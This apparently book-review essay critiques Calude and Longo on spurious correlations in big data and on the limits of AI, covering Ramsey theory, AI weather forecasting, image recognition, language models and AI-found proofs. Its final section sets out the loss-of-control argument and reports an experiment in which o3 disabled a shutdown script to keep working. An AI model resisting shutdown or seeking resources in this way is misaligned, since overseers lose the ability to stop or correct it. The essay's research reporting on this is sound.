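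Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, accept that data analysis is useful to science and try to prove that it cannot replace theory. They begin with prediction by analogy, which means finding a past situation like the present one and seeing what followed. Poincaré proved that a wide class of deterministic systems almost always return close to an earlier state, which would supply such situations, but the wait can be extremely long. Suppose one urn holds 100 numbered balls and a second urn is empty. Every second, someone draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. On average, the balls take about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds to all return to the first urn, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. The wait grows exponentially with the number of variables.

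Their main argument comes from Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. If one colours each number from 1 to 9 red or blue, three equally spaced numbers will always share a colour. Eight numbers are not enough, since the colouring RRBBRRBB contains no such triple. Adding a red 9 makes 1, 5 and 9 all red, and adding a blue 9 makes 7, 8 and 9 all blue.

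One can prove this without going through all 512 colourings. Suppose that 5 is red and that there is no triple.

1. The numbers 4 and 6 cannot both be red, because 4, 5 and 6 would form a triple.
2. If both are blue, 2 and 8 must be red to avoid the triples 2-4-6 and 4-6-8. But then 2-5-8 is red.
3. So one is red and the other blue. Say that 4 is red and 6 is blue; the opposite case is its mirror image. Then 3 must be blue (because of 3-4-5), 9 red (3-6-9), 1 and 7 blue (1-5-9 and 5-7-9), 8 red (6-7-8) and 2 blue (2-5-8). Now 1, 2 and 3 are all blue.

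Bartel van der Waerden proved that the same holds for any number of colours and any length of pattern, if the list is long enough. Ramsey's own theorem is a similar result about relations. Among any six people, for example, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. For Calude and Longo, the colours stand for whatever an analyst records. A long enough database must contain regularities even if someone filled it by tossing coins, and those regularities do not help predict the next toss.

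They then argue that most regularities are of this useless kind. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and a string of digits random if no program can produce it from a shorter description. Fewer than one binary string in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than itself, because there are not enough shorter strings. Almost all long strings are therefore random, and Calude and Longo conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

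### Where the proof falls short

This conclusion does not follow, because the count treats all possible strings as equally likely, and real databases are far from a random selection. In a test that Calude and Longo themselves cite, the best compression software shortened files by 13.6 per cent on average. They calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits has less than one chance in 10⁸² of shrinking that much, so the files were almost certainly not random. Their definition of "spurious" is also too broad. It would include even the link between height and weight, since a random table could contain that link by luck.

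The Ramsey argument is sound mathematics, but the database sizes it needs are often unrealistic. The best general upper bound that Calude and Longo give, by Timothy Gowers, is a tower of exponents far beyond the size of any possible database. The true sizes may be much smaller, but they still grow quickly. A two-colour list must have more than 15 billion entries to guarantee 30 equally spaced entries of the same colour. Yet a list of a million coin tosses will contain about 32 such patterns on average, because there are some 17 billion places where one could occur. An analyst who keeps searching will therefore find false patterns by chance in databases much smaller than those in which the theorem guarantees them.

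Statisticians call this the problem of multiple testing. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. *What Follows from all that Data?* (Hosni and Landes, 2025) describes this threshold as still the most used. With 1,000 unrelated variables, about 24,975 of the 499,500 possible pairs will pass this threshold by chance. *Caveat emptor* (2019), a paper on the use of big data for human development, warns that analysts can easily mistake such results for discoveries.

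An analyst can remove most false results by requiring much stronger evidence for each pair or by retesting the apparent correlations on new data. About 1,250 of the 24,975 false results would pass a second 5 per cent test, and about 60 would pass a third. Calude and Longo mention further statistical tests only briefly, though in practice they filter out many false results.

However, new data from the same source cannot reveal that the world is about to change. In the same year as Anderson's essay, Google launched a service that estimated flu levels from web searches. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points and kept the terms that matched best. The result agreed closely with data they had held back, but by early 2013 the service was predicting more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the US health authorities recorded. David Lazer and colleagues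 (2014) blamed this partly on changes Google had made to its search engine.

Background knowledge matters even for a single test. Hosni and Landes discuss a well-known example in which Harold is a member of the US Congress. Very few US citizens are members of Congress, so by the usual logic of significance tests, Harold is probably not a US citizen. The mistake is obvious to anyone who knows that only citizens can sit in Congress, but it can't be detected from the numbers alone.

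Published responses have tended to develop the argument or approach the issue differently. Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, use it to measure how much pattern is unavoidable. If one links every pair of items in a large set with a red or a blue line, at least about a quarter of all triangles must have a single colour. They suggest that only an excess over this minimum can be meaningful. They tried this on the 1984 voting records of 435 members of Congress, linking members who had voted alike, and found patterns far stronger than chance would produce. This sensible use of Ramsey theory shows that unavoidable patterns need not hide real ones.

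The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch comes closer to defending Big Data. In *Big Data and Causation*, a reply to another critic, he agrees that random data can contain excellent correlations that predict nothing. But he thinks an algorithm that keeps making reliable predictions has probably found real causes, or good stand-ins for them, at least sometimes. His view differs from both Anderson's slogan and the idea that correlations from large databases are mostly worthless.

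### Hurricanes as a test

Weather should be hard to forecast from data without theory. Calude and Longo quote physicists who name weather forecasting as a field where predictions from observations alone soon run into difficulties. Succi and Coveney, in *Big Data* (2018), argue more generally that no data set is big enough for a system very sensitive to inaccurate data. The atmosphere also hardly ever repeats itself. Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find a close match for the weather over a whole hemisphere.

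AI models still forecast hurricanes extremely well. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the US National Hurricane Center has used such models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and storm strength about as well. Multiple testing cannot explain these results, because the model made its forecasts before the storms existed.

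The model succeeds because it learns how conditions in one place change over a few hours, given the conditions around it, and such situations recur all the time. It does not depend on finding an earlier day when the whole atmosphere was in the same state, so Calude and Longo's argument from long waiting times does not apply to it. Poincaré's limit still applies, which is why the model produces many possible futures for each storm instead of one.

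This success does not prove Anderson right either, because physical theory went into the data. DeepMind said in 2025 that it had trained its hurricane model on records of nearly 5,000 storms and on a reconstruction of past weather over the whole Earth. Meteorologists make such reconstructions by running a physical model of the atmosphere and repeatedly correcting it with measurements, using the model's equations to fill in winds and temperatures where nobody measured them. AI forecasts usually start from an estimate of the current weather that meteorologists produce in the same way.

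This dependence may not last. In December 2024 Mihai Alexe and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts presented a model that uses only observations, both for training and as the starting point for its forecasts. They reported useful forecasts up to five days ahead. Predicting what the training data do not contain is harder. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes from the training data of another AI weather model, which then consistently underestimated category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there because it had been trained on similar storms elsewhere.

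## Longo's claims about artificial intelligence and the record since

The last five sections of chapter 3 have the same headings as Longo's 2019 talk on machines and caricatures, *Des hommes et des machines*. The talk is about neural networks that recognise images. Longo considers them a real breakthrough, but thinks they lack what makes animals good at recognising things, which is a body that acts and to which some things matter more than others.

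### The caricature and the cat

The cartoonist Plantu drew Jacques Chirac with a single line, and anyone old enough to remember his presidency recognises him. Longo explains this with two terms adapted from René Thom. "Saliences" are the visible features of a face, and "pregnances" are those that mean something to the observer, such as a smile or a way of thrusting out the chin. When we meet a school friend after thirty years, most of the saliences have changed, but we still recognise the smile. An eagle can spot a mouse behind a bush 200 metres away, yet it ignores a photograph of a mouse one metre away because it can't eat it.

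Forgetting is part of this skill. A child learning to catch a ball has to ignore its colour and attend to its path. Longo thinks emotion and purpose determine which details an animal forgets.

Under the heading "Telling a cat from the imitation of a cat", Longo argues that a child who once dares to stroke a cat, a little afraid, will know what a cat is for life, whereas a network needs thousands of labelled pictures. The same reasoning would apply to a person who crawls about and miaows, though this example is not his. The person shares few salient features with a cat, and we get the joke because we understand what the person is doing.

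### How layers find what stays the same

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. One neuron cannot compute "one or the other, but not both" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* is at least 0. It must switch on for either input alone, so each weight exceeds *t*. Their sum then also exceeds *t*, so the neuron wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published limits of this kind in 1969. Adding a second layer removes this limit. In the first layer, one neuron detects "at least one" and another detects "both". A neuron in the second layer switches on when the "at least one" neuron is on and the "both" neuron is off.

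Many image networks begin by sliding small filters across the picture. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the next one turns the row 0, 0, 0, 9, 9 into 0, 0, 9, 0, with a peak where dark meets light. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 becomes 0, 9, 0, 0. The largest value is 9 both times, so a neuron that keeps only the largest value responds the same way in either position. Mathematicians call a feature that stays the same under such changes an invariant. Later layers combine edges into more complex shapes. The network learns its filters during training. Its answer is compared with the label a person gave the picture, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

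Longo calls the result a far from trivial imitation of animal memory, but a pale one, because a calculation alone selects the details to ignore. He concludes that such systems will make absurd mistakes. His examples include a network that took meaningless black and yellow stripes for a school bus, and another that took a parking sign for a well-stocked refrigerator. He grants that better algorithms and more data help, but thinks only meaning can guarantee robustness.

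Some early evidence supported him. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly judge such pictures by shape, but the networks mostly went by texture, which a line drawing doesn't have. Larger networks trained on more data later closed most of the gap. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a very large network, with no body or fear of cats, chose the shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people and 20 to 30 per cent for most earlier networks.

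Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested current models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. So Longo identified a real weakness that small changes to a question still expose, but it now affects a minority of easy questions.

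His other test case was driving. He compares it to hunting, because a driver's eyes anticipate the path of everything that moves. In his presentation of the Italian sister volume, Longo said that self-driving cars worked very badly. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. They predict where other road users will go, as Longo says a driver must, but they do it by calculation.

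### A theorem that does not limit AlphaGo

In the same presentation, Longo tries to use a negative result to show a limit on AI. In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied a learner that sees a sample from an unknown distribution and must choose a finite set of points with nearly the highest possible probability. They proved that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether this can always be done, because the answer depends on the size of the continuum. Longo infers that no uniform method can find the optima that machine learning needs. He says that a mathematician must invent a new technique whenever a machine moves to a significantly different field, so AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, can play Go and little else.

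DeepMind had already refuted this in 2017 with AlphaZero, which used one algorithm to teach itself Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. The theorem concerns arbitrary distributions over an infinite set, but a computer distinguishes only finitely many values. Longo's practical example is also wrong. He says a Houston cancer centre bought Watson, "a cousin" of AlphaGo, in 2016 and threw it out in 2021. Watson was an IBM system unrelated to AlphaGo. The project began in 2012 and had stalled by early 2017.

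Longo could have used the better example of Kellin Pelrine's 2023 games against a superhuman Go program. Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 by slowly surrounding the program's stones in a way that a human player would have noticed.

### What a language model does

Longo discusses large language models (LLMs) in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, an essay published after the book in the collection *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, eds., 2025). He describes an LLM as a probability distribution over sequences of words. For example, after "Marie's favourite dish is", the word "pizza" is more probable than "wood". A program that always picks the most probable word gives the same answer to a given prompt every time, so developers add randomness.

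Suppose that "pizza" has probability 0.5, "pasta" 0.3 and "fish" 0.15, and that all other words share the remaining 0.05. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 2 chooses randomly between "pizza" and "pasta", in the ratio five to three. Top-*p* sampling with *p* = 0.9 keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, which here also includes "fish". Longo says that the makers of LLMs added this randomness to make people believe the machine is creative. A more ordinary reason was that always choosing the most likely text produces dull, repetitive text, as Ari Holtzman and colleagues found in the 2019 work that introduced top-*p* sampling.

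He also describes an LLM as a search through huge networks of existing sentences, a sort of vastly improved Google. Some products search the web, but the model itself contains only weights. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about four bytes each, that is some 60 terabytes of text, nearly 4,000 times the 16 gigabytes needed to hold the model's eight billion weights. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they can't store most of their training text, and they compute each next token from patterns in the weights.

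Longo's description also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it try many solutions and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way in 2025, without giving it worked solutions at that stage, and its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. This training rewards correct answers, whether or not the text resembles what people usually write, which weakens Longo's argument that LLMs are bound to produce a mechanised average of common sense.

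The argument still has some force where answers can't be checked. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write short stories, some with ideas from an LLM. Readers rated the stories written with LLM ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

### Hurricanes and jazz singers

Longo compares the new text an LLM produces, which is often unpredictable, to the shape of a hurricane, and calls both "emergence". A hurricane forms when the conditions are right, and nobody calls it creative, however surprising its shape. In the same way, a cloud does not invent the aunt's profile we may see in it.

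He contrasts this with novelty that belongs to a history. A jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard takes a risk in front of an audience, and her emotion and sense of that risk shape what she sings. The astronomers who first pictured the planets as seen from the Sun also took a risk, because the data didn't require it and it went against common sense. Longo thinks every new situation calls for a little of this invention, which he traces back to animals moving about in space.

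The comparison is right that surprise alone is not creativity, but it is no basis for predicting what machines will be able to produce. If novelty requires a living body with a history, nothing a machine writes can count, however good it is, and no experiment could prove Longo wrong. But machines have already produced novelty if the test is whether people can then do things they couldn't do before. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players since 1950, which found that the players made better decisions and tried more new moves after AlphaGo.

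### The proofs of 2026

The essay makes two claims about mathematics that are easier to test. Longo writes that LLMs cannot produce proofs by contradiction, because these require longer chains of connections than current methods, and perhaps any methods, allow. He also writes that, in general, every new proof requires inventing new concepts and structures. He presents this invention as human work, bound up with emotion and metaphysics.

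The first claim was already out of date when the collection came out in December 2025. That July, LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The first problem was to find how many lines of a certain kind an arrangement can contain. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, and the natural way to rule out any other number is to suppose that an arrangement with that many lines exists and derive a contradiction.

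Much harder problems fell in 2026:

- Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly faster than *n* itself. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this, so for some fixed δ > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets with more than *n*^(1+δ) such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).
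- The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 concerns maps given by polynomials. It says that if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.
- The local smoothing conjecture of 1991 limits how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October and put the proof into the proof-checking language Lean a day later, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which people had settled in three dimensions only in 2025.
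- In November a proof obtained with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

The local smoothing proof shows that long chains of reasoning are no barrier. The Neubauer Collegium at the University of Chicago, which hosted a talk by Longo, summarised him as saying that digital methods rely on immense databases and "brute force". The Jacobian result counts against that description. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is highly unlikely to be found by brute force and extremely quick to verify. To check it, one calculates the stretching factor and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place.

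Tao's remark does not settle whether the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture contains a new concept, but Longo's second claim fails as a limit on machines regardless. Either a machine invented a new concept, or a new proof can overturn a famous conjecture without one.

Longo has a better reply in his 2019 talk, where he said that computers "give wings" to mathematicians by taking over purely formal steps, but that research will lose its meaning if universities and funders prefer "heroic" computational proofs of old problems to people who work on new ideas. All four results of 2026 answer questions that people had asked at least 35 years earlier. Collas (2026) also sees mathematics as a way of deciphering the world rather than a stock of results. Collas takes this view from the mathematician William Thurston, who asked how mathematicians advance human understanding. By that standard, a proof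 is unfinished until people have understood it, and Tao's word "digestion" fits the work that remains.

This reply defends the value of human mathematics, and the results of 2026 do not refute it. But anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that machines cannot find deep proofs. Machines may also learn to choose good problems, and nothing in Longo's argument rules that out.

### Wages and understanding

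Longo's political argument starts with the claim that the "myth of replacement" lets employers lower wages, whereas machines that assist workers raise their skills and so their pay. He thinks the publicity around computers' victories at chess and Go led young people who play competitive video games to believe that they are worth nothing next to a machine and should accept any working conditions. In Shin's study, however, professional Go players learned from the machine.

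Longo cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson for the contrast between replacing workers and assisting them, and Brynjolfsson's later research partly supports Longo. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In a 2025 version, they found that the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI automates work instead of assisting it, and that the effect appeared more in employment than in pay. Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). None of these studies isolates Longo's mechanism, in which the fear of replacement lowers wages even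 if the machine can't do the job.

The evidence better supports Longo's worry about learning. He asks why anyone should study if a machine can answer every question. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey during mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17 per cent lower when they took an exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. These results fit both Longo's fear and his hope for cooperation between people and machines.

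Researchers now face the same problem. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (November 2026), had 1,665 entries, while the two previous editions drew about 800. The committee still lets authors and reviewers use AI, but it now allows each author at most five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Longo was right that people can produce results without understanding them, but here the experts responded by asking authors for more understanding.

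He also argues that contempt for knowledge helps authoritarian leaders, who speak in short, violent slogans and want followers who do not try to understand. He says the richest promoters of superhuman AI finance politicians whose slogans remind him of Hitler's. He offers no evidence that AI caused this style of politics, which long predates chatbots. Surveillance, which he also criticises, is stronger evidence of an alliance between AI and authoritarian power. In 2023 Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the technology helped them suppress later protests.

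In *L'empire numérique*, Longo and Lassègue place these worries in a longer history. They argue that digital technology is above all a kind of alphabetic writing, in which a computer uses some strings of signs to rewrite others, and they extend the criticism to attempts to mechanise the law. Their view of machines is also fairer than Longo's in the essay. They say that mechanisation helped make slavery illegitimate, and they accept that people in countries with corrupt institutions may have good reasons to want digital courts and schools.

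Longo titled another essay *The Evil of Banality* (2025), reversing Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil". He was already worried about banality in 2019, when he said that counting citations by machine pushes researchers towards whatever the majority already thinks.

### The singularity

Longo defines the "singularity" as the moment when a machine becomes more intelligent than a human being. He treats it as a myth that its promoters have been announcing for ten or twenty years. He mostly asks why so many people with no stake in the AI business welcome the idea. He does not discuss the argument that such a machine could escape human control.

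The closest he comes is a quotation from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, which he used in the 2019 talk. Simondon wrote that a machine can go wrong but cannot revolt, because revolt requires a profound change of goals. The usual argument about loss of control does not depend on such a change. A system that can plan and act to complete the task its makers gave it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not complete the task once it was off. It has similar reasons to acquire money, computers or access.

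This has already happened on a small scale. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave OpenAI's o3 model mathematics problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down if a shutdown script ran. In 7 of 100 runs, the model disabled the script and kept working. The outcome did not depend on whether the problems meant anything to o3. To answer the argument, Longo would have to show that machines will never plan and act well enough to resist people, or that people will be able to stop them.
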